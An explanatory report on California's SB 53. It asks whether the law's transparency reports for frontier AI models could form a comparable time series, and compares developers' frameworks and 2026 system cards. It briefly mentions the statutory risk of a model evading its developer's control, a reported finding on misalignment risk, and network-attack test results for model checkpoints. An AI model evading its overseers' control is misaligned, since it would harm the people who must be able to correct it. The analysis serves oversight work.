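# California SB 53 transparency reports as a record of frontier AI models over time

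## What does SB 53 require at a model's release, and what would make the reports a time series?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other duties, it requires the developers of these models to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. How much these reports can show about changes in the models and their risks over time depends first on what the law requires developers to include.

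Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

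SB 53 builds on two kinds of document that developers were already publishing. A system card, or model card, describes a single model, its tests and its safeguards, and usually appears on the day of release. A frontier AI framework explains how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. It includes the developer's capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework in advance, and the transparency report then gives the results of applying it to one model.

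### The contents of a transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code lists eleven items for transparency reports. Every frontier developer must provide the seven descriptive items, and large frontier developers must also provide the other four, which are summaries.

| Required item | Who must publish it | What a run of reports could show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | Every frontier developer | Nothing about the model |
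| A way for a person to communicate with the developer | Every frontier developer | Nothing about the model |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | Order and spacing of releases |
| Supported languages | Every frontier developer | Languages added or dropped |
| Supported output modalities, such as text or images | Every frontier developer | New kinds of output |
| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | Shifts in what the model is for |
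| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | Every frontier developer | Rules tightened or relaxed |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework | Large frontier developers | Which risks the developer examined |
| Summary of the results of those assessments | Large frontier developers | What the developer concluded |
| Summary of the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers | How much outsiders took part |
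| Summary of other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Large frontier developers | Reviews and safeguards applied to this model |

Most of the descriptive items are basic product information. The release date matters most here because it supplies the time axis. Languages, modalities, uses and restrictions are easy to compare because they are lists. If one report gives text as the only output and the next gives text and images, a reader can see the difference without knowing anything about testing. None of the seven items indicates how well a model performs or how dangerous it might be.

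That information, where it exists, is in the four summaries. All four depend on the developer's own framework, because they cover assessments the developer carried out under it. The statute sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries. A developer could satisfy the item on results with a page of test scores or, apparently, with a short statement that the model stayed below every threshold. A developer must also report the extent to which it used outside evaluators, even if it used none, but the law does not require it to say how long an evaluator had or what the evaluator could see.

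A developer can comply by publishing the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card. This spares developers duplicate work, but a system card may mix statements the law requires with statements the developer chose to add, and section 22757.12(c) does not require the developer to mark which are which. The cards also differ greatly between companies. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing of 11 September, observed that they "vary widely in detail and depth" and warned that this can make some models look safer than others when they are not.

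Anyone building a record from these reports should work from the statute itself, because short summaries of it blur the two tiers of developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that all frontier developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, so an assessor relying on it would wrongly mark a smaller developer's report as incomplete. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has a summary that still awaits a second editor's check. It mentions transparency reports only as a duty of large frontier developers, so an assessor relying on it would not know to look for a smaller developer's report.

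### How the definition of catastrophic risk limits the summaries

The mandatory summaries cover one class of risk. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material and the possible harm is very large: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's contribution to that harm must also be material, whether it comes from developing, storing, using or deploying the frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

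- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in conduct that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

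A risk must both meet the test of scale and fit one of the listed kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents these as alternatives. That would make the definition much wider than the one in force, because expert help with a weapon would count whatever the size of the harm.

As a result, developers can leave much of what they test out of the reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed many other risks of frontier models, including deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion, bias, false content and job losses. SB 53 doesn't require a summary of any assessment of these. It also doesn't cover harm that builds up through thousands of small frauds, because no single incident would be large enough. The clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so on its wording it excludes a model that helps a skilled attacker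 who stays in charge throughout. A developer's framework may well cover that case, and many system cards may discuss it, but readers can't count on finding it in every card.

The exclusion for public information also makes comparison over time harder, because what is public changes. Suppose a model can give instructions that no website carries, and a website publishes them the next year. The same output from the same model would then no longer fall under the definition.

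### No general duty to report capabilities

None of the eleven items requires a developer to describe its model's general capabilities. Developers don't have to report scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks they use to compare models), skill in coding or mathematics, or the length of task a model can complete unaided. The legislature found that public trust would benefit from greater awareness of frontier AI capabilities, but a finding explains a law's purpose and creates no duty.

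Statements about a model's capabilities enter the reports in two ways. The main one is through summaries of risk assessments. A developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the framework sets such a threshold for help with biological weapons, and the developer tests a new model against it, the transparency report has to summarise that assessment and its result. The developer chooses how much detail to give about that capability.

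All other disclosures are voluntary, though the statute encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices. A developer that reports coding scores in one system card and omits them from the next does not violate section 22757.12(c), and the assessor cannot infer anything about the model from the omission.

### How the bill came to this form

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have given readers more to compare. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. It would have required independent audits, and safety protocols before training. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and convened a working group of academic and policy experts.

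In June 2025 the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which policy draws on developers' expertise, since they know their own technology best, while making sure that others can check their claims. They favoured public disclosure of tests before deployment, of capabilities as well as risks, because such tests give an early indication of how a model may affect society. For outside evaluations, they also wanted disclosure of rigour, such as the evaluator's time and depth of access, and of independence, including whether the developer paid the evaluator and restricted what it could disclose. They argued that without this information the public cannot judge how much weight an evaluation deserves.

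In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines, as announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 16 July, a transparency report would have contained the results of risk assessments by the developer and any third party it contracted with, and the steps taken in response. It would also have given the time and extent of each third party's access before deployment, whether the third party was independent, and any constraints on what it could assess or disclose. If a deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it went ahead. The committee proposed that the reports also disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what the developer did about it. This would have come close to requiring a time series on dangerous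 capabilities.

Amendments of 5 September removed much of this. According to the committee's later analysis, they addressed opponents' concerns, simplified the disclosures and split developers into two tiers, with a less detailed report for those below $500 million in revenue. The reports now had to include only summaries of results, and the extent of third parties' involvement rather than details of their access. Capability thresholds were still required in the framework but no longer in the reports.

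The same amendments made assessments of risk from internal use confidential. The July text would have required large developers to publish these assessments on their websites. SB 53 as signed instead requires them to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule, and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. The public record therefore starts when a developer makes a model available to others. A model used only internally, perhaps for months, need not appear in a transparency report during that time.

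There is currently no federal equivalent to fill these gaps. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require audits and evaluations before deployment, but none had become law as of late 2026, according to Tam's legal briefing *United States*.

### What would make the reports a time series

People who have to judge where AI development is heading, as well as its present state, are the most likely to want such a series. The clearest example is the group of nearly 100 experts from 30 countries who worked on the International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk adopting useless measures if they act early and being overtaken by a sudden advance in capabilities if they wait. A series of comparable reports would help show whether dangerous abilities grow gradually from version to version or in jumps.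 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as an answer to the same dilemma, since the law generates evidence for later policy. California's Department of Technology is another likely user because it must make recommendations each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

A time series consists of observations of the same quantity, measured the same way and ordered by date. Transparency reports must meet four conditions to form one.

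Each observation in a time series must describe the same kind of thing, here a released version within one model lineage. A lineage consists of successive versions that an assessor treats as one line, such as the Claude Opus models. SB 53 helps by attaching every report to a particular release, but it leaves large developers to explain when a change is substantial enough to need a new report.

To form a time series, the reports must also measure the same variable each time. Findings about biological weapons in two successive reports are comparable only if both reports use the same definition of what counts as dangerous. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk for all developers, but each developer sets its own thresholds within that definition.

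The method is the condition that the law does least to secure. Suppose a developer reports that one model solved 40% of the tasks in a test and its successor 60%. What the reader sees is a sum:

reported change = change in the model + change in the measurement

If the developer used the same tasks, the same tools and the same number of attempts, the second term is close to zero and the 20 points come from the model. If it replaced the easier tasks or allowed more attempts, a reader who has only the two percentages cannot separate the terms. Statisticians call such a change in method a break in series. SB 53 offers some help in finding breaks, because a large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not have to give this notice if it changes a test without changing the framework.

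Finally, readers need to know where the gaps are. Reports follow releases, so they arrive at irregular intervals, and a long gap may mean that a developer released nothing, judged a change too small to report, or failed to publish. Section 22757.12 does not create a central list of covered models to check the reports against. Developers may also redact some information, though they must generally describe the kind of information they removed and why.

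The legislature seems to have wanted something close to a time series. It found a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting and for legislation that would track the frontier of AI research. The reporting is now mandatory, but only its headings are standardized, since the section prescribes no template, tests or scale for results. Objectivity is hard to establish when each large developer assesses its own models by its own framework. The Assembly committee noted before the final vote that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. That may change. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a panel advising the governor recommended in November 2026 that California set state standards for safety, security and transparency, which the legislature would still have to enact.

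## Which models and which changes require a new report?

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a release only if the model was trained with enough computing power, people outside the company can use it, and it differs enough from what the developer released before. Readers often can't tell which unmet condition explains a missing report, because the developer judges all three and only has to explain publicly how it judges the third.

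### Computing power

Because the California Legislature counts later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, a model can become a frontier model through an update, as in this invented example:

| Version | Operations added | Running total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.1 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.2 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |

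Version 1.2 is the first that needs a report, even though its update used less computing power than the one before. The series of reports therefore starts partway through the lineage, with no earlier report to show how much of version 1.2's ability was already present in version 1.0. Later versions built on 1.2 remain covered, because each update adds to the total computing power.

It is harder to tell whether the statute covers distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The statute doesn't mention the computing power used to train the teacher, so under its wording a distilled model could fall below the threshold even if its teacher is far above it.

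The law probably doesn't cover companies that build on someone else's model either. The definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^24 of its own. The result is a frontier model, but the company itself has used only 1% of the threshold, so it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer and wouldn't have to publish a report.

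Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because computing power is not among the eleven items a transparency report must contain, so they have to estimate it. A common rule of thumb is that an initial training run takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data.

The framework that xAI (2025) published for its Grok models illustrates how little this can settle. It ends with a disclosure about training data, which another Californian law requires. There xAI puts the size of its datasets at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" and gives neither parameter counts nor computing power. For a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives:

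- with 5 trillion tokens, 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold;
- with 50 trillion tokens, 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 operations, above it.

Both figures are consistent with what xAI has disclosed, and neither includes reinforcement learning, which the statute counts. xAI also disclosed that training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast began in about September 2024. These dates don't establish whether the four models grew out of one training run, in which case the run's full compute counts toward each model, or were trained separately, in which case each has to reach 10^26 operations on its own.

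Any list of covered models drawn up outside the companies is therefore partly guesswork. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments took models below the threshold out of the bill and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's yearly review of the definitions must now consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but it can only recommend changes.

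A published system card doesn't show that SB 53 applies to a model. OpenAI has a voluntary Preparedness Framework and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* written for legal compliance. OpenAI notes that the voluntary policy does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could assess a model under that policy and publish a card even if SB 53 didn't apply.

### Deployment

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require a public launch, so giving one paying customer access is enough. It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so a developer can give a model to a government testing institute or hire outsiders to attack it without having to publish a report.

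The words "primary purpose" matter most for restricted releases. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 40 security companies, which use it to find flaws in their own software and tell the developer how it behaves. If the primary purpose is for the companies to use the model, the report is due on the day they get access. If the primary purpose is evaluation, no report is due until a wider release, which may come months later or never. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish its reasoning about which purpose is primary.

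Some developers plan for restricted releases in their frameworks. xAI may limit the full functionality of its models to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. It also says that a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use might still be worth releasing to some trusted parties if it helped defenders more than attackers. Such a release would count as deployment because those parties would be using the model.

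Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an exception that could leave such a report nearly empty. Google normally carries out what it calls a critical capability assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It may skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, for example "to a small number of trusted testers", if its internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 requires a report if those testers are mainly using the model, but not if they are mainly evaluating it. A required report may therefore have no full assessment to summarise, in which case it would add a date and a list of languages to the series but very little about risk.

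Staged releases also make the timing of reports harder to interpret. A developer must publish the report when the first third party gets the model for use. If the developer opens the same model to the public two months later, SB 53 does not clearly require another report. Anything it learned in between need not appear. The "release date" in the report may also refer to either event, so an assessor measuring the interval between versions could be off by two months.

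Federal contracts may create further gaps. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract forbade publishing a report, a model used daily at a federal agency could lawfully have none.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The statute does not define "substantially modified". Section 22757.12(a)(6) instead requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so a reader may never learn what test they apply.

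SB 53 doesn't define "new" either, which gives a developer some discretion. A new model needs a report however little it differs from the last one, while a modified version needs one only if the change is substantial. A model trained from scratch is clearly new. But if a developer continues training an existing model for several months and gives it the next version number, the result could count as either a new model or a modified version.

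Google's criterion is the most detailed available. Google DeepMind dates version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026. Version 3.0 called for a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1 keeps that condition, explicitly ties it to whether the model has been substantially modified, and adds that Google must also believe the gain could "materially undermine the justification" for regarding the model's risks as acceptable.

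The added condition should produce fewer reports. If a model became much better at writing software but remained far from every level at which Google would consider it dangerous, version 3.0 would require a new assessment because of the improvement alone. Under version 3.1, Google could conclude that its reasons for accepting the risk still hold and that it has not substantially modified the model. Fewer Google reports after April 2026 therefore wouldn't show that Google is changing its models less.

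Under version 3.1, Google carries out a "material capability change assessment" after each round of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training run). Google bases this on the model's origin, size, modality and general benchmark scores. It may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities to confirm that the model is still below the relevant levels. Version 3.1 gives no figure for what counts as "material".

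Under Google's wording, the baseline for this check is the last version that went through a full assessment, which guards against a long run of small changes that nobody reports. Suppose Google regards a gain of eight points on some benchmark as material, and a model that scored 40 at its full assessment rises to 43, 46 and then 49 over three updates. If Google compared each update with the one before, it would find a gain of three points every time and would never reassess the model. But the third update is nine points above the last fully assessed version, so it meets the first condition.

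Even so, the record would mislead readers about the pace of change. If the third update also met the second condition, readers would get one report at 40 and another at 49, so steady progress would look like a jump. Any rule that requires a report only after a large change has this effect.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, finds that the new version's clearer process makes it easier to understand when Google reassesses a model. It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This criticism is fairly strong here because an outsider could perhaps verify a benchmark gain but not what Google believes about its own justification.

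OpenAI's position is much less clear. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the framework, OpenAI treats its "Safety and Security Model Report" as the equivalent of SB 53's transparency report, but it never states when a model is "substantially modified" under the law.

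OpenAI's closest rule on which changes require a new report is its rule for updating model reports, which covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

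OpenAI may well apply the same rule in California, where it sells many of the same models, but it hasn't committed to doing so. The rule also concerns updates to an existing report, while SB 53 requires a report for each substantially modified version. If OpenAI replaced the old text, readers who hadn't saved the earlier edition would lose a data point. They could lose another because of the exception for a forthcoming model, since the final state of the outgoing model might never be recorded.

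xAI gives no usable criterion at all. Its framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, is meant to comply with SB 53, yet it contains no account of when a changed model needs a new report. The closest passage is in a list of things that xAI "may publish", which includes sharing benchmark results with "relevant audiences" upon "new major releases". xAI doesn't define a major release, and a relevant audience need not be the public. The framework does set numerical limits for deployment, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. These don't fill the gap. A version that answers 1% of such questions and a successor that answers 4% would both pass, and nothing in the framework indicates whether a fourfold rise makes the successor substantially modified.

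Anthropic names its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that meets SB 53 and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Section 22757.12(a)(6) applies to the compliance framework, so a criterion in the scaling policy doesn't necessarily determine when a report is due. Anthropic has also proposed a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". Its outline of the proposal doesn't define "substantially modified", and neither does SB 53.

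Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have also published safety frameworks, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares with others in the industry in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR treats the timing and frequency of evaluations as a common element but stresses that each policy takes its own approach. Having such a policy isn't evidence that a company has a covered model, because the major developers adopted frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them. A testing schedule also doesn't establish which changes require a new report, since a company might retest a model every few months and still regard none of the updates as substantial.

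The published criteria are easiest to compare when applied to the same kinds of change. The OpenAI column uses the company's rule for models under the EU's AI Act, the only rule it states.

| Change to a released model | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better at coding, far from any dangerous level | Reassess | Probably no reassessment | Update only if the case for accepting the risk is weaker |
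| Large gain that brings it close to a dangerous level | Reassess | Reassess | Update |
| Same capabilities, weaker safeguards | Not covered by the wording | Not covered by the wording | Update if risk rises materially |
| Same capabilities, much faster | Unclear | Unclear | Update if risk rises materially |

A model that moves from one row to another may therefore get an entry at one company but not at the other, so counting reports is a poor way to compare how quickly the two companies' models are changing.

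### Variants, checkpoints and withheld models

Developers don't always release models as a sequence of numbered versions. They sometimes sell one model under two names, offer faster variants, replace a model without renaming it, or withdraw a model before launch.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, is a fairly easy case. Fortune (2026) reported that it did markedly better on coding tasks than earlier models, according to OpenAI's own data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. If it met the compute threshold, a report was due whether the model counts as new or modified, since a model that enters a higher risk category has changed substantially on any sensible reading. OpenAI published a system card for the model, so the series has an entry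 for it. A watchdog group claimed that the release violated SB 53. OpenAI disputed this and told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

GPT-5.3-Codex's fast variant, Codex-Spark, is harder to classify because the answer depends on how OpenAI made it. If the variant is the same model on faster hardware, it has not been modified. If OpenAI compressed the original and trained it further, the original's computing total counts toward the variant's, and the need for a new report depends on whether the change was substantial. If OpenAI trained a separate small model on the original's outputs, the variant may be below the threshold. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, so the framework's rule on updates doesn't show how the company judged either model at the time.

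A faster variant of a model can pose more risk than the original even if it is no more capable. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 5% of attempts, and attempts are independent. In the time the original needs for one attempt, a variant ten times as fast can make ten, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Both versions would get the same score on a test that measures success per attempt. If the variant has no report of its own, the assessor should leave its place in the series blank rather than copy in the original's results.

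Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same Anthropic model with two levels of safeguards. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, which a filter doesn't change, so one report should be enough for both names. That report was due if the 5.1 model was new or substantially modified. A single set of capability tests can describe both products. But if an assessor compares results for an earlier Mythos model with light safeguards to results for Fable 5.1 with heavy ones, the later model may seem less able to help with an attack even though its underlying ability has grown. Assessors therefore need to know which safeguards were on for each result.

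The version number in GPT-6.1 Sol is part of a product name and has no legal effect, though it suggests a modest update to GPT-6 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Sol is a new model, it needs a report however modest the update was. If it is a modified GPT-6 Sol, whether it needs one depends on the criterion that OpenAI hasn't stated. OpenAI does list the release of an updated model among the points at which it may run lighter evaluations to decide whether a model report needs updating. It could then publish a separate report, a revised edition of the old one, or nothing. Separate reports would be the most valuable, because two closely related models tested a short time apart offer some of the cleanest comparisons available. If OpenAI published nothing, an assessor couldn't tell whether it had carefully decided that no report was needed or had broken the law.

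A single name can also cover two different models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tested two checkpoints (states saved during training) of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated computer network. One completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. Providing the checkpoints for testing was not deployment, so the tests required no report. If Anthropic later switched customers to a different checkpoint, a report was due only if the difference was substantial under its compliance framework.

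The observed success rate doubled between two checkpoints with the same name, from three in ten attempts to six in ten. This is weak evidence of a real difference. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. But ten attempts each are also too few to rule out a large improvement. If a report gives a result for "Claude Mythos Preview" without identifying the checkpoint, nobody can later repeat the test on the same model or know whether the next report starts from the same checkpoint.

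Models that never reach customers do not appear in the series. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. Unless OpenAI had already given the model to a third party mainly for use, it had not deployed the model and did not have to publish a transparency report.

These omissions are unlikely to be random, because a developer has most reason to withhold a model when its tests go badly. If five successive models scored 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a test of some dangerous ability, and the developer released nothing that scored above 45, the published series would end at 40. A reader might conclude that progress had stopped, even though scores were still rising by ten points with each model.

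## What has been published since January 2026, and in what form?

Anthropic released at least twelve Claude models or pairs of models between February and November 2026 and published system cards for at least eleven of them. OpenAI also published system cards, but the public evidence on its releases is less complete. For Google, Meta and xAI, the evidence covers their safety frameworks but not their reports on particular models.

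### The releases and their documents

"Unknown" in the table means that the evidence is inconclusive, not that a document is missing or a developer broke the law. RSP is Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and FCF is the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53.

| Release | Document and date | Framework named in the opening summary | Out by deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | System card, February, 212 pages | Unknown | Unknown |
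| Claude Mythos Preview | System card, 7 April | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | System card, 16 April, 232 pages | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | System card, 28 May | RSP | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One system card, June | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | System card, 30 June | RSP | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | System card, 24 July | RSP | Sources conflict |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One system card, 1 September | Unknown | Yes, by date |
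| Claude Opus 5.5 | System card, 22 September | RSP and FCF | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | System card, September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | System card, October | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unknown (released 9 November) | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | System card, February | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | System card, 23 April | Unknown | Unknown |
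| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Unknown (released from 3 September) | Unknown | Unknown |

The timing is clearest where a launch announcement and a card have the same date and the announcement links to the card, as with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Anthropic published the 232-page card alongside the model. 9to5Mac reported the launch of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the date on the model's card. The page count for Opus 4.6 comes from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a post on the personal blog ypyl.

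Opus 5 is the only release with conflicting dates. The title page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated Friday, 24 July. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) puts the release on Thursday, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's published summary of its training data, gives 23 July. SB 53 requires the report before or at deployment, so a day could matter. The conflict doesn't show that Anthropic was late, because a title page doesn't record when a file went online. An assessor would need an archived copy of the website from 23 July to settle it.

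Axios also counted Opus 5 as the fourth Claude 5 model in under two months. The table has only three cards for that period because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September likewise covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Counting product names would therefore wrongly suggest that reports were missing.

The most recent Anthropic releases in the table are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* dates to 9 November. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic tested the underlying model extensively before release and found that high-stakes risks from misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer did not intend) remained low. This second-hand account is enough to record that Anthropic made a finding, but not to establish what the company published or when.

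SB 53 may not cover all the models in the table, which lists fifteen releases from two companies. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 legal briefing, puts the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at "only a handful" and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. Some of the fifteen may be below that threshold, or the briefing's count may be too low.

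The wording of the system cards is the best clue to which models SB 53 covers. Anthropic says in its Sonnet 5 *System Card* (2026) that it tested the model's level of risk as outlined in its RSP. The equivalent sentence in its Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) adds the FCF, its framework for SB 53, so Anthropic appears to treat Opus 5.5 as covered. The earlier wording doesn't show that Sonnet 5 was exempt. It is also unknown whether SB 53 covers Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic describes as a small model.

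### Google, Meta, xAI and other developers

Two broader surveys cover what other developers have published about safety. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Framework versions found by Zhu | Index grade for risk assessment | Index grade for information sharing |
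|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2 | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 2 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 5 | D− | D |

The grades are a poor guide to SB 53 reports because the panel considered research papers and a company survey as well as model cards, and the information-sharing grade includes lobbying on AI policy. Still, the gap between the first three companies and the other two suggests that an assessor will have less information about Meta and xAI. The Institute found that xAI's evaluations contained no data on the ability to do AI research, so a time series of that ability for xAI's models had no starting value as of June.

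Zhu found that xAI published no account of any of the four revisions between its five versions. This isn't evidence that xAI violated SB 53, which has required a justification only since January 2026, and only for material modifications.

The list of covered developers may be longer. Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver each have two framework versions in Zhu's collection, though that alone doesn't show that SB 53 covers them. *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, still treats the choice of which companies such laws should cover as open.

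### A check against the eleven statutory items

Opus 5.5 is a useful example because Anthropic has described it in a card, in a launch announcement and on its Transparency Hub, which summarises each recent model in a table (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the items SB 53 requires appear in at least one of the three.

| Statutory item | Where it appears for Opus 5.5 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Card, title page | Present |
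| Way to contact the developer | No row in the Hub's table | Unconfirmed |
| Release date | Announcement gives 22 September; Hub gives only the month | Present |
| Languages | No row in the Hub's table | Unconfirmed |
| Output modalities | Hub: text, text-based artifacts and diagrams | Present on the Hub |
| Intended uses | Card and announcement describe the model's strengths | Partly present |
| Restrictions on use | Hub links to the Usage Policy | On a separate page |
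| Risk assessments | Card, executive summary | Present |
| Results of assessments | Card, with more on alignment in the August Risk Report | Present, partly spread |
| Extent of third-party involvement | Card mentions external testing; announcement names METR and Frontier Design | Spread |
| Other steps under the framework | Card describes safeguards | Present |

Risk summaries are easier to find than basic product information. For example, the card's executive summary states that Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Readers can use the Hub to find out what kinds of output the model produces. This makes a time series harder to build, because the basic items are the easiest to compare.

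The statute also leaves unclear whether a developer may spread the items across linked pages. The text, in AGORA's copy, allows them to form part of "a larger document" but doesn't mention a set of linked pages. A developer could argue that a card which links to its usage policy includes that policy by reference. An assessor should therefore record these items as "on a separate page" rather than "absent".

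Whether a model card states the use restrictions or only links to them affects the record, even if the law allows links. Suppose a developer bans a use in March, links to its policy from a card published that month, and lifts the ban in June by editing the policy page. A reader who follows the March card's link in July will find the June rules, not the ones that applied when the model came out.

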